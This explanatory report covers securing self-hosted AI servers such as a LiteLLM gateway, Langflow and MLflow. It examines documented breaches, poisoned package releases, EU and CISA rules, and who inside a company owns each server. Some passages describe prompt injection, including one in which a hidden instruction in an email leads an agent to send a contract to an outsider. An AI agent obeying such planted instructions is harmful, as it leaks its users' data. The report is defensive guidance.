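Anyscale's best reply is that a login can't replace a safe network, which is a good reason to keep the network controls but doesn't justify leaving the login off. Ray's tokens never expire and are sent unencrypted, so someone listening on the network could steal one. An operator who put a cluster on the internet because it had a login could end up less secure than before.

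### The case for safe defaults

People trying out new software copy commands from the setup guide and may stop reading once the software works. LiteLLM's example key has a comment above it, but nearly one in ten public gateways accepted that key in February 2026.

Two versions of Ray show the difference between a warning and a default. In version 2.59, an operator who starts a cluster's main machine without a token gets a warning in the log, but has little reason to read it because the cluster works. In version 2.61, the same command fails with a message to create a token, which the operator has to deal with before the cluster will start.

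A maker can change a default once for everyone who installs the software afterwards. If the maker relies on a warning instead, every operator has to find, understand and act on it.

Makers can fairly reply that changing a default creates problems for users. With the login on, every machine and program that connects to a Ray cluster needs the token, including the tools that collect its performance figures. If a company upgraded without preparing, its machines could stop working together. Some annoyed operators would turn the login off permanently. Anyscale introduced the login gradually, which gave customers time to prepare.

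Changing a default can also look like an admission that the old one was flawed. Under the CVE rules, if a maker changes a default to address a vulnerability, other organisations that assign CVEs should agree that there was one. A maker who expects bad publicity as a result might delay improving a default.

The best answer to the objection that safe defaults create extra work for operators is that the maker can automate much of it. From version 2.61, Ray's tool for launching clusters creates the authentication token and copies it to each machine. Operators who want an open cluster can still change a setting, so under a safe default only those who knowingly choose the riskier arrangement have to act.

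LiteLLM has adopted some safe defaults too. According to LiteLLM's security advice, the administrator's login page blocks an address that enters more than ten wrong passwords within a minute. This hinders guessing but doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with the example key on the first attempt. Generating a random key during setup would solve that problem for new installations.

The makers' argument is therefore a better reason not to call something a defect than to leave it unchanged. Even safe defaults can't make a stolen administrator account harmless or stop an operator from deliberately turning off a protection.

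### What EU law requires of makers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will settle part of this argument for makers who supply software commercially in the EU. It covers "products with digital elements", which include software and devices. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

From then on, manufacturers will have to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a secure default configuration, according to the legal text in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025). A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a custom-made product. For an ordinary product, documenting an unsafe default will probably not be enough to meet the requirement for a secure one. Manufacturers may still argue about what "secure" means, because the requirements depend on an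 assessment of each product's risks.

Manufacturers already have to report some problems. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to notify the authorities of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and of severe incidents that affect a product's security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
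| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within a month |

The malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026 came after these duties began. Suppose the Act applied to BerriAI, the release counted as a severe incident, and the company became aware of it when an outside researcher reported it at 12:06 UTC. The early warning would have been due by 12:06 the next day and the full notification by 12:06 on 24 October.

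The reporting duty covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026) and, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Manufacturers don't have to search old products for problems, but a customer's complaint or a news report can start the 24-hour reporting period. The argument over whether a problem is a software flaw or a setup error could return here, because a manufacturer that sees an unset master key as the operator's mistake may conclude that there is no vulnerability to report.

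### How far the law covers free software

The Act covers a free download if the maker supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The European Commission says that supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer doesn't make money from it. The Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to a project that someone else is responsible for.

Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* summarises the Commission's July 2026 guidance, which treats a paid enterprise edition as a sign of commercial activity. LiteLLM has one, so BerriAI is probably a manufacturer under the CRA if it supplies the product in the EU, and the CRA may also cover the free edition Pellworth uses. But the guidance is not binding, and authorities or courts could decide differently.

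The Act has a separate category, the open-source steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software used by businesses but do not sell it. A non-profit foundation that hosts such a project is a typical example. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting by developers, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024).

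Stewards must also cooperate with the authorities. The Eclipse Foundation's presentation *Cyber Resilience Act* says they must report vulnerabilities and incidents only to the extent that they are involved in development. Unlike manufacturers, they don't face administrative fines, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, confirms that the full obligations on manufacturers don't apply to stewards.

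A foundation could therefore publish an orchestrator that has its login turned off by default and not break the rule on secure defaults. A company that built that orchestrator into a product and sold it in the EU would be the product's manufacturer and would have to supply it with secure settings. If Pellworth downloaded the free version from the foundation for its own use, no manufacturer would have that duty, and Pellworth would have to turn on the login.

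## Which controls would have stopped the recorded compromises

Advice on protecting AI servers usually comes as a long list. eSecurity Planet, for example, follows its account of Wiz's decoys with seven recommendations, from prompt updates to tested incident plans. All seven are sensible, but Pellworth can't do everything at once and needs to know what each measure would prevent. A control is useful if it breaks a particular chain of events, so the best test is to try it against attacks that researchers have documented:

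- **Example key:** a stranger logs in to LiteLLM with the master key printed in its setup guide.
- **SQL injection:** a stranger reads LiteLLM's database through a flaw in its login check (CVE-2026-42208).
- **Public workflow:** a stranger makes Langflow run code through a workflow that needs no login (CVE-2026-33017).
- **Browser attack:** a malicious web page uses an employee's browser to run code on Langflow (CVE-2025-34291).
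- **MLflow webhook:** a stranger makes MLflow fetch cloud credentials and return them (CVE-2026-64849).
- **March release:** operators install LiteLLM versions that attackers uploaded with stolen publishing passwords.
- **October release:** operators install a version that LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed for an attacker.

In the table, "stops" means the control would have kept the attacker from getting credentials or running code. "Limits" means the control would have reduced the damage or worked only under some conditions. Each rating is a judgement based on the published accounts. It assumes the operator had only that control and the attacker started outside the company's network with no stolen password.

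| Control | Example key | SQL injection | Public workflow | Browser attack | MLflow webhook | March release | October release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private network | Stops | Stops | Stops | Nothing | Stops | Nothing | Nothing |
| Separate login in front | Stops | Stops | Stops | Limits | Stops | Nothing | Nothing |
| Updates within a day | Nothing | Stops | Limits | Stops | Limits | Nothing | Nothing |
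| Limits on outbound connections | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Isolation of executed code | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits |
| Fixed versions and a three-day wait | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Stops | Stops |
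| Replacing exposed keys | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Inventory | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

No single control would have stopped all seven attacks. The smallest combination that would have is installing updates promptly, pinning versions with a waiting period before adopting new releases, and using either a private network or a separate login. The waiting period delays updates, so an operator who wants both needs a rule for which updates can skip it.

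### A private network

Pellworth could move its gateway to a private network that staff reach through a VPN, an encrypted connection into the company's network. Strangers could then not send requests to the gateway, so they could not use the example key or exploit the SQL injection flaw. Putting Langflow and MLflow on a private network would likewise keep strangers from reaching Langflow's public workflow and MLflow's webhook test.

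A private network doesn't stop the browser attack or a poisoned release, because the employee's browser and the machine that downloads the malware are already inside it.

Developers have to connect to the VPN before they can work, and outside services can no longer call the server. A public appointment assistant is harder to accommodate because visitors have to reach it. Pellworth could keep Langflow private and write a small public program that passes on only the visitor's question, but someone would have to maintain that program.

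Adding a login is worthwhile even when a server is on a private network, because one infected laptop puts an attacker inside that network. People there may also have tolerated weak passwords because the network felt safe. This is the main objection to relying on a private network, but it doesn't justify leaving the server on a public address.

### A separate login

A separate login is a program in front of the server that checks each visitor before passing on their request. Companies often connect it to their staff accounts. It has to be separate because LiteLLM's own login was the weak point in two of the cases.

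A program in front of the gateway can also remove the conditions that some attacks need. According to LiteLLM, the login bypass that used the Starlette flaw worked only if an outsider could send the gateway a request with a site name of their choice. The bypass fails if the program in front passes on only requests with the correct name.

Whether the new login would have stopped the browser attack depends on its settings. If its cookie had been as permissive as Langflow's, the malicious page could have used both cookies.

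Staff may barely notice one more login, but Pellworth's applications also call the gateway, and each would need its own credential for the program in front of it. A login also does little to restrict people once they have logged in. The Hacker News (2026) describes how a default low-privilege LiteLLM account could gain full administrator rights through the flaws that Obsidian Security found. An operator who relies on a login therefore still needs to install the updates.

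### Prompt updates

Updating within a day of the vendor's advisory would have fixed the SQL injection flaw well before the first recorded attack. Attacks on Langflow's public workflow and MLflow's webhook began in less than a day, so daily updates would have protected only some of their operators.

The browser attack left operators more time, since VulnCheck listed it as exploited about a month after Obsidian described it. The "stops" entry in the table assumes that operators could get a fix in that month.

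Updating doesn't fix the example key, which Expert Insights calls the more durable problem because LiteLLM still ships with it. Updating also doesn't invalidate stolen keys. If someone copied Pellworth's provider keys through the SQL injection flaw on Monday and Pellworth updated on Tuesday, the thief could still use them on Wednesday.

Each update could break the four applications that depend on the gateway, so somebody has to test it first. Several updates may need testing in a short period. In November, LiteLLM said it would ship the fixes from its Trail of Bits review over three to four weeks.

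### Fixed versions and a waiting period

With fixed versions, a build installs exactly the package versions on a list until someone changes the list. A waiting period makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, such as three days. Pellworth needs both, because a developer who updated the list on the afternoon of 21 October could have added the malicious LiteLLM version to it.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the best evidence for this control. In March, the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, compared with LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the index. A three-day wait before installing new versions would have been about 28 times as long as necessary to avoid the malicious ones. The October version was on PyPI for 104 minutes.

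PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the March versions, or roughly 780 a minute. Since LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs didn't pin a version and took the newest one. Automated builds account for many of these downloads, so the estimate doesn't show what share of users left the version unpinned.

PyPI recommends fixing package versions with a lock file, which records a checksum for every package as well as its version. A list of version numbers alone doesn't detect a changed file. For container images, the equivalent is a digest, which identifies one exact image, whereas a label can be moved to another version.

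Container images also need a waiting period, because PyPI's settings apply only to Python package installers. Pinned versions had protected LiteLLM's official image in March, but in October the image itself contained the malware, and according to Cornelißen even the tag "v1.107.0" pointed to the infected image. An operator who waited three days for Python packages but not for images could still have installed the malware.

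Pinning the Trivy scanner by hash instead of by version tag would also have helped LiteLLM's own pipeline in March. Dholakia and Jaff later planned to pin versions and to have LiteLLM wait before adopting new releases of third-party packages.

The most serious objection to waiting is that it delays security fixes. A three-day wait would have been harmless for the SQL injection flaw, since attackers took more than five days to exploit it. For the flaw in Langflow's public workflow, the same wait would have left the server open for 52 hours after the attacks began, even if a fix had come out with the advisory.

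PyPI's answer is to make exceptions to the waiting period. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose package updates, skip it by default for security updates, and developers can override it for a particular package. Exceptions work well when an advisory identifies the fix, but an attacker who could publish a convincing advisory might use one to get malware installed sooner.

Pinned versions can also preserve old flaws. eSecurity Planet advises operators to check that other applications don't pin LiteLLM to a vulnerable version. The main burden on developers is reviewing the list of pinned versions regularly.

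Waiting to install a new release works only if someone else detects the problem in the meantime. PyPI works with researchers who scan new packages for malware, and their work doesn't depend on victims. It also receives reports from concerned users. In March there were 13, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. If everyone waited three days, malware that the researchers missed might go undiscovered for that long. Waiting is also a weaker defence against malicious code that stays inactive for a week.

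### Limits on outbound connections

An outbound limit lets a server contact only approved destinations. Pellworth's gateway needs to contact three model companies, its tools and its own inference server, so its list of approved destinations would be short.

Such a list would have blocked the malware's main route for sending out data in both poisoned releases. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) says the March malware sent its data to one domain and checked another for further instructions. According to Cornelißen, the October malware sent the stolen data, encrypted, to a domain named after LiteLLM. A filter that looked for passwords in outgoing traffic would probably have missed the encrypted data, and a list of known bad domains would have helped only after someone added the new domain.

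The control still only limits these attacks, because attackers can send data through approved services, as they did with GitHub earlier in the March campaign. Some who attacked Wiz's decoys used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to learn whether their commands had worked. A filter that covers only web traffic can miss these lookups.

Limits on outbound connections don't stop SQL injection. The attacker opens the connection and the gateway returns the data in its reply, so the gateway never has to contact a new destination. MLflow's webhook test also returned its results in a reply. An outbound limit could have prevented that theft only by blocking MLflow's request to the metadata service, and that request doesn't pass through a firewall at the edge of the company's network.

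An allowlist takes more work to maintain on some servers than others. A gateway's list rarely changes, but developers often connect an orchestrator to new tools, and each connection would need approval. If approval takes a week, someone will probably ask for a rule that allows everything.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Narrow, short-lived credentials would have reduced the damage from all seven attacks but stopped none of them, because they don't keep an attacker out. A narrow credential permits only what its user needs, and a short-lived one soon expires. For example, a monthly spending cap on a provider key limits how much a thief can spend with it.

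Cloud permissions deserve the most attention because other protections against their misuse have failed. In Wiz's test, a stricter metadata service setting didn't protect the machine running LiteLLM from someone with administrator access to the gateway. If that machine's cloud account had only been able to write its own logs, the stolen credentials would have been of little use.

The owner's GitHub token on LiteLLM's Agent Platform had broad access. A token limited to one repository would probably have kept the attacker away from the release pipeline. Wang explains that GitHub issues this kind of token after two-step login and doesn't ask for the second step again before sensitive changes. The owner's two-step login therefore gave no protection once the attacker had the token.

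A short credential lifetime helps less than it seems to, because thieves can use what they steal quickly. On the decoys that hrbrmstr described, they tried stolen credentials within ten seconds. The October malware also requested credentials from the metadata service, and while it was running it could presumably have requested new ones whenever the old ones expired.

Limiting the scope and lifetime of tokens can interrupt developers' work. A narrow token fails when a task outgrows its permissions, and a short-lived one fails when the program that renews it breaks. Some services also don't offer narrow enough permissions. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes how GitHub's MCP server could receive access to all of a user's private and public repositories, which let a malicious tool copy private content into a public one.

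### Isolation of executed code

In the Langflow attacks, isolation would have left the attacker with little beyond computing time.

It does not stop SQL injection or the MLflow webhook attack, because neither runs the outsider's code. LiteLLM's database runs the query, and MLflow's webhook function sends the request.

How much isolation helps against the poisoned releases depends on where the operator installed the package. Malware on a build server has little to steal if the build is isolated and contains no passwords. On the gateway, the malware is part of the program that needs the provider keys, so isolation can protect the rest of the machine but not the keys.

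The NSA recommends treating every tool an agent runs as a potentially high-risk action and confining it with the operating system's own restrictions. Developers must then work out which files and connections each tool needs, and a missing permission can look like a bug in the tool. Code sometimes escapes confinement, as it did from LiteLLM's guardrail restrictions. A separate container or virtual machine is usually harder to escape than a filter inside the same program, though it also needs updates.

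### Replacing exposed keys

LiteLLM published the example key, so an operator should treat it as exposed from the first day. Replacing it takes a few minutes and stops the attack.

Replacing a key would also have stopped the October release, but only LiteLLM could have replaced it. Operators who installed the malicious version could only reduce the damage afterwards.

According to Martin, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins less than three hours after PyPI quarantined the package. An operator who learned of the attack from the quarantine and spent the afternoon finding out who owned each key would have been too late to protect some of them.

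The affected machine also has to come off the network before anyone replaces its keys. According to OSV, the March malware installed a service disguised as system telemetry and, on Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, also started a new group of containers. If Pellworth had put new keys on a machine where the malware was still running, it could have lost those too.

Keys can also leak without a break-in. On 18 March, LiteLLM reported that some guardrails had copied whole requests into its logs, including callers' keys in readable form. The fix didn't invalidate keys already in the logs, so operators had to replace them.

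Companies put off replacing all their credentials at once mainly because it is disruptive. After the October attack, LiteLLM began revoking every token on its internal systems and vendor platforms, and temporarily removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation. A company that has never practised this may find that something important still depends on an old key.

### An inventory

A list of servers and package versions would not have stopped any of the compromises by itself, so the entry "nothing" appears seven times in its row of the table. But most of the other controls depend on the list. Pellworth can't update a Langflow server or replace the keys on it if nobody remembers installing it.

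The list has to include packages installed as dependencies of other packages. CircleCI, which runs automated builds for other companies, warned customers in a March notice, *Reminder*, that they might have installed LiteLLM indirectly. It told them to check builds from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, a window that ends almost three hours after the quarantine time PyPI reports. An operator with no record of what each build installed would have had to treat every build in that window as compromised.

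Keeping the list up to date takes work, and developers may see it as paperwork. A manual list also goes out of date quickly when people start and stop servers every few days. The NSA suggests scanning the company's network regularly and comparing each scan with the last, since MCP servers may change the ports they use.

### What official guidance recommends

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, written with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CDO Magazine, the guidance recommends limiting AI systems' access to sensitive data and starting with low-risk uses. Pellworth could have followed this advice by first trying its support agent on public help pages instead of customers' accounts. This would have reduced what an intruder could find, but would not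 have made it harder to get in.

The NSA's guidance on MCP, published the same month, is more technical. It recommends outbound filters that list specific addresses, isolated tools, minimal permissions, a formal process for tracking flaws, and an inventory with versions and update history. Most of these controls limit an attack in the table. None of its nine recommendations is to replace keys after a leak or to wait before installing a new release, so an operator who followed only this document could still have installed LiteLLM's poisoned releases.

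The document covers some dangers that don't appear in the seven cases. It advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next, because that output can contain hidden instructions for an agent. It also warns that an MCP server's behavior can change after a user has approved it, often without a new approval request. Pinning a version doesn't help if another company runs the MCP server, because that company decides when to change it.

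The NSA prefers that organisations run their own MCP servers for private data. This reduces the risk of sending clinics' records to an outside company, but it gives Pellworth another server to update and more packages that could contain malicious code.

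## Who answers for these servers inside an organisation

Someone has to carry out each of these controls, and someone with enough authority has to insist that it's done. Pellworth's gateway had neither. It started as one developer's experiment, and nobody decided whose job it was to update it or replace its keys.

If a clinic asked who was responsible for the gateway, Pellworth could truthfully name the engineer who maintains it, the manager accountable for it, the executive who accepted its risks, or the company itself. If people confuse these kinds of responsibility, an urgent task can go undone while everyone believes it has an owner.

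### Work, accountability, risk and liability

Suppose LiteLLM releases an urgent security fix. The manager of Pellworth's visit-summary feature asks the platform team, which runs the company's shared servers, to wait ten days before installing it because the update might disrupt a product launch.

An engineer installs the update, and the head of the platform team is accountable for it. She has to explain a late or failed update even if she gave the work to a colleague or a contractor.

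Whoever agrees to the delay, knowing the danger, accepts the risk. The feature's manager would benefit from waiting, but he shouldn't make this decision, because an intruder could also take the keys and traffic of three applications that he doesn't manage. Someone with authority over all four applications should decide, such as Pellworth's chief technology officer (CTO). The CTO should set an end date, or the ten-day exception could easily become permanent. If nobody decides, Pellworth runs the same risk without anyone having accepted it.

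Legal liability depends on laws and contracts, and an internal chart can't change it. If an intruder copies clinics' notes during the delay, the clinics would bring any contract claim against Pellworth, because their contracts are with the company, not its engineer. Some laws also let authorities penalise individual directors. The maker may have legal duties of its own, but they don't normally release the operator from its promises to customers.

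### The RACI chart

Many companies record these assignments in a RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed) chart. Each row is a task and each column is a person or role. "Responsible" here means only doing the work. The accountable person answers for the result, consulted people give advice beforehand, and informed people are told about it.

When LiteLLM needs an urgent update, Pellworth's on-call engineer is responsible for installing it and the head of platform is accountable. The security lead is consulted about how urgent the update is, and the four application teams are informed before the gateway restarts.

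A task can have several people doing the work but only one accountable person. If the head of platform and the security lead were both accountable for the update, each could reasonably assume the other was checking it. Naming a whole team as accountable causes the same problem.

Two people can still check each other under this rule. LiteLLM's release process required one engineer to start a release and another to approve it, and a RACI chart could list both as responsible. One person would still have to answer for whether the approval requirement worked, including whether someone had weakened it to publish faster.

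A responsibility chart has gaps, because nobody can list every task in advance. It may have no row for a new kind of attack, for example. Each server therefore needs an accountable owner, one named person or role that must answer for its security, whoever does the work. The owner deals with anything the chart doesn't cover.

### Four possible owners

The team that sets up a server usually owns it by default. It knows why each setting is there and what an update might break, and it can make changes without a handover. This is the best arrangement for an experiment that lasts a week, but it tends to fail when the experiment succeeds and the server stays in use. The developer who started Pellworth's gateway has a job building features, and his manager judges him on them. A month later, three other teams rely on the gateway, which he maintains in his spare time.

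A central platform team maintains servers as its main job. It can share night duty among several engineers, and one update to the gateway protects all four applications. But it may know little about how people use the servers. It could keep Langflow up to date without noticing that the support agent can read every customer's record. If it takes three weeks to approve a new server, developers may start their own without telling the platform team, which then can't maintain them.

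The security department follows advisories and has no product launch to protect. Wiz argues that gateways deserve the same protection as a company's most important security systems, which also supports giving this department a large say. The department can typically find a problem but not fix it, so it sends a report to another team, which has other priorities.

Putting the security department in charge of the server solves that problem but leaves the department inspecting its own work. According to FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial supervisor, financial firms must separate the management of technology risk from its control and from internal audit. The chief security officer may also do the control work if sufficiently independent, and the supervisor judges each case in proportion to the firm. Pellworth has only one security lead, so it can't copy a bank's structure, but it can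 ensure that the person who checks the gateway isn't the one who maintains it.

The fourth possibility is that a business owner answers for the servers, with support from specialists. Pellworth's head of support knows what the email agent is worth and how clinics would react to a leak, and she can decide that the agent isn't worth its risks. But she may approve technical arrangements she can't evaluate. In that case, the specialists think she has accepted a risk that she thinks they have removed. A shared gateway also has no natural business owner, because it serves four products.

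At Pellworth, the platform team should own the gateway, the repository and the Langflow server, since a mistake on any of them affects several products. The head of support should own the support agent and decide which mailbox and records it may use, while the head of platform answers for updating Langflow and isolating the code it runs. They need to write down this division of responsibility, or each may expect the other to remove access the agent no longer needs.

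Surveys of companies about who "owns AI security" can't show which arrangement works best, because one respondent may be thinking of rules about staff using chatbots and another of the gateway. It would be more useful to name the server and ask who could replace its keys tonight.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. These figures cover all kinds of software, not just AI servers. Unclear ownership is only one possible cause of the delays, since companies with a clear owner may also lack staff or need to test each update.

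### Assigning Pellworth's gateway

In one workable assignment, the head of platform is the gateway's accountable owner, and other people are accountable for the few tasks that need their authority or independence.

| Task | Who does it | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the gateway for company use | CTO, advised by the security lead | CTO |
| Hold the master key | Two platform engineers | Head of platform |
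| Install updates | On-call platform engineer | Head of platform |
| Review exposure every month | Security lead | Security lead |
| Pay the model bill | Finance manager | CTO |
| Disconnect the gateway at night | On-call platform engineer | Head of platform |

The gateway creates a risk for every product that uses it, so the CTO approves it. The approval should record which applications may use the gateway, what data they may send, and when the CTO will review the decision. Without that record, someone could later treat approval of an experiment with invented notes as permission to send real ones.

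Two engineers can get the master key from a secret store, so the company still has access when one of them is away. The store should record each use. Each extra person who holds the key is someone else a thief could steal it from. The finance manager doesn't need it to pay the bill, and application developers don't need it to use their virtual keys.

The security lead reviews exposure by trying to reach the gateway from outside Pellworth's network. If she finds a public address, the head of platform has to remove that address or ask the CTO to accept the risk. The security lead is accountable for an accurate review, not for the repair.

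The finance manager may notice a problem before the engineers do. In July 2026, a fault in LiteLLM stopped some Claude Code users from getting the lower price for repeated text, according to LiteLLM. Teams at the affected customers spent two to three times as much per day for the same work. Every request still succeeded, so the only signs of the fault were the bill and the record of cache use.

A thief using Pellworth's keys could produce a similar bill. The finance manager can't tell theft from a software fault, but he can report a doubled bill the same day. If he waits for the monthly accounts, a thief could use the keys for several more weeks. The CTO is accountable for the budget because only the CTO can decide whether the applications are worth what they cost.

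### Who may switch it off at night

Pellworth's on-call engineer can disconnect the gateway without asking anyone. The four applications would lose access to their models until morning, but clinics could still use the appointment software.

Suppose a night without the gateway costs Pellworth $2,000, while an intruder left alone until morning would cost it $60,000. If disconnecting the gateway prevented the whole loss, it would be worthwhile on average whenever more than one alert in 30 was real. If it prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be one in 15. Disconnecting can therefore be worthwhile even if most alerts are false, so the engineer shouldn't need proof of a break-in before acting. She also shouldn't be criticised for a reasonable false alarm, because she will then wait for certainty next time.

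"Switch off" should usually mean disconnecting the machine from the network but leaving it running. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises guidance in which CISA tells federal agencies to save data in memory first, because it disappears when a computer loses power. That data could show Pellworth what the intruder ran and which keys they took.

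Cutting off the gateway doesn't stop someone who has already copied a provider key, because that person can send requests directly to the model company. The engineer must also be able to disable Pellworth's keys at all three model companies. If the chart lets her disconnect the server but leaves those accounts with a colleague who is asleep, she can't stop a copied key from being used.

### When the accountable person cannot act

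Imagine that Pellworth has filled in its chart but hasn't changed anyone's access. At 11 p.m. on a Friday, the on-call engineer sees requests from an unfamiliar address that use the master key. She phones the head of platform, who agrees they should cut off the gateway at once.

Neither of them can do it. An outside contractor controls the firewall and works office hours. The accounts at the model companies belong to the finance manager, who is asleep. Company policy requires the CTO to approve any interruption to customer features, and the CTO is on a flight until 8 a.m. That leaves the intruder nine hours. By comparison, a suspected AI agent on one of Amazon's decoys finished 94 actions in less than 13 minutes.

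Under the chart, the head of platform must explain the loss on Monday. She made the right decision, but Pellworth had made her accountable without giving her the power to act on it. The CTO kept that power and should either answer for the nine hours or have handed it over in advance.

Before naming an accountable owner, Pellworth should check whether that person can do four things without further permission:

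- disconnect the server
- disable every key stored on it
- delay a product launch to install a fix
- spend money on urgent outside help

If the head of platform can't do one of these, someone who can must be reachable at any hour. The easiest way to check is a practice run one evening in which the on-call engineer, without help, disconnects a test gateway and disables a test key at each model company. She may discover that one account sends its login codes to a former employee's phone.

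Giving more people access to provider accounts creates more logins for a thief to steal. If a provider offers a role that can disable keys but not create or read them, the engineer should have that role. If it doesn't, Pellworth could keep an emergency login in the secret store and alert several people whenever someone uses it.

### A demonstration server whose builder has left

In spring, a Pellworth developer built a Langflow demonstration for a trade fair and gave it a public address. She left Pellworth in June. When a serious Langflow flaw became public in August, nobody remembered the server.

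Field Effect recommends finding affected Langflow installations through server lists, checks of external exposure and records of application ownership. An ownership record that still names the departed developer would help Pellworth find the server but not a person who could update it. The company needs a rule for this, and the simplest is that a server passes to its owner's manager on the day the owner leaves.

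If there is no record, the cloud bill may show which team is paying for the server. That team's manager becomes the accountable owner, even if he had never heard of the server, because he can decide whether to keep it or shut it down.

A public server with a dangerous flaw shouldn't stay online while Pellworth searches for its owner. The platform team should be free to disconnect it first. Anyone who still needs the demonstration will probably complain, which also identifies an owner. The platform team shouldn't delete the machine yet, because Pellworth needs to know whether anyone broke in. If it can't tell, Field Effect advises replacing all the keys connected with the server.

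### A gateway that nobody chose

A developer who got the poisoned March release of LiteLLM by installing MLflow may never have heard of LiteLLM. It would be unfair to blame her for not evaluating a package she didn't know about, but packages that arrive this way won't be removed unless someone is responsible for them.

The person who chose MLflow should be accountable for the packages installed with it, because she can update MLflow, replace it or stop using it. The head of platform should be accountable for giving her a complete list of those packages and warning her when one becomes dangerous. Without that list, she is answering for something she can't control.

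Other software has the same problem. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) describes a flaw in Apache Axis, a web framework that many older Java applications contain. In November, CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. An agency's accountable official might first have had to ask every software supplier whether its product contained Axis.

Responsibility also depends on whether LiteLLM runs as a gateway or is only installed as a library, a package of code that other programs use. A library has no master key to assign and accepts no outside requests, but it could still contain malware, so someone must be responsible for updating it. If a developer later starts the gateway program from that package, the server needs an accountable owner like any other.

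### An agent that uses an executive's token

Pellworth's sales director wants an agent to prepare her weekly report. The agent needs only one folder of sales figures, but the quickest way to connect it is with her own token, which also gives access to contracts, salaries and her email. Later, a hidden instruction in an incoming message causes the agent to send a contract to an outsider, and the logs record the director as the sender.

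The director is accountable for lending her access and for deciding that the report was worth the risk, if someone had told her how much the token gave access to. The developer who made the connection is responsible for that work. The director is also the agent's accountable owner, because the agent serves her and she can stop it, so she answers for what it did.

But she couldn't have known that a message would contain a hidden instruction, and she had no practical way to inspect each action. The head of platform answers for the rule that agents on Langflow must have their own accounts with narrow permissions. If that rule existed and she let the director ignore it, she accepted a risk without the authority to do so.

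Rank makes this harder, because a junior engineer will probably not refuse a director who wants a report by Monday. The rule should therefore allow the platform team to refuse anyone except the CTO, who would have to approve any exception in writing. The owner's token that LiteLLM left on its Agent Platform shows how damaging such a shortcut can be.

### The key that stayed valid

LiteLLM's master key leaked in May and still worked in October, even though it was on the company's list for revocation. Recording the task had not ensured that anyone finished it. If someone had reviewed unfinished revocations once a week, the key would have come up about 19 times.

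Making one person accountable might have prevented this, but that person could still have seen that the key was marked and assumed a colleague had cancelled it. The task should end only when someone, preferably not the person who cancelled the key, tries it and the server rejects it.

A less serious failure at LiteLLM followed a similar pattern. Three days before a stable release, someone at the company filed a ticket that correctly described a memory problem. A developer fixed it in a later version, but nobody added the fix to the version about to become stable. A customer's gateways then crashed repeatedly between 7 and 9 September, and LiteLLM accepted full responsibility in its report.

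In both cases, the company had recorded the danger but had not acted to remove it. When a key leaks, the accountable owner should see every revocation that is still pending and be able to shut the server down if the key still works after a set time. For LiteLLM's agent server, even a generous one-week limit would have expired months before the attack.

### CISA's directive for US federal agencies

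US federal agencies have less freedom than Pellworth to decide how long a repair can wait. Civilian agencies in the executive branch must follow CISA's binding operational directive *BOD 26-04* (2026), which excludes national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence community.

The deadline depends on whether the server is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker gains total or partial control. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, reproduces all sixteen combinations. These are the deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalog:

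| What the flaw allows | Publicly exposed server | Other server |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attack, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Automated attack, partial control | 3 days | 14 days |
| Attack that isn't fully automated, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Attack that isn't fully automated, partial control | 14 days | 14 days |

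Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) wrongly gives a three-day deadline for every KEV flaw that allows total control. The full table allows 14 days if the server isn't publicly exposed and the attacker can't automate the attack. Tenable also points out that CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE. An agency must determine for itself whether the server is exposed, so it can't work out its deadline unless someone reliably reviews exposure.

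*Critical RCE in IBM Langflow Triggers CISA Emergency Deadline* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Langflow's CVE-2026-9198 entered the catalog on 4 August and that agencies had until 7 August to fix or disconnect affected servers. LiteLLM's CVE-2026-40217, the flaw in its guardrail tests, entered on 18 November with a deadline of 2 December, 14 days later.

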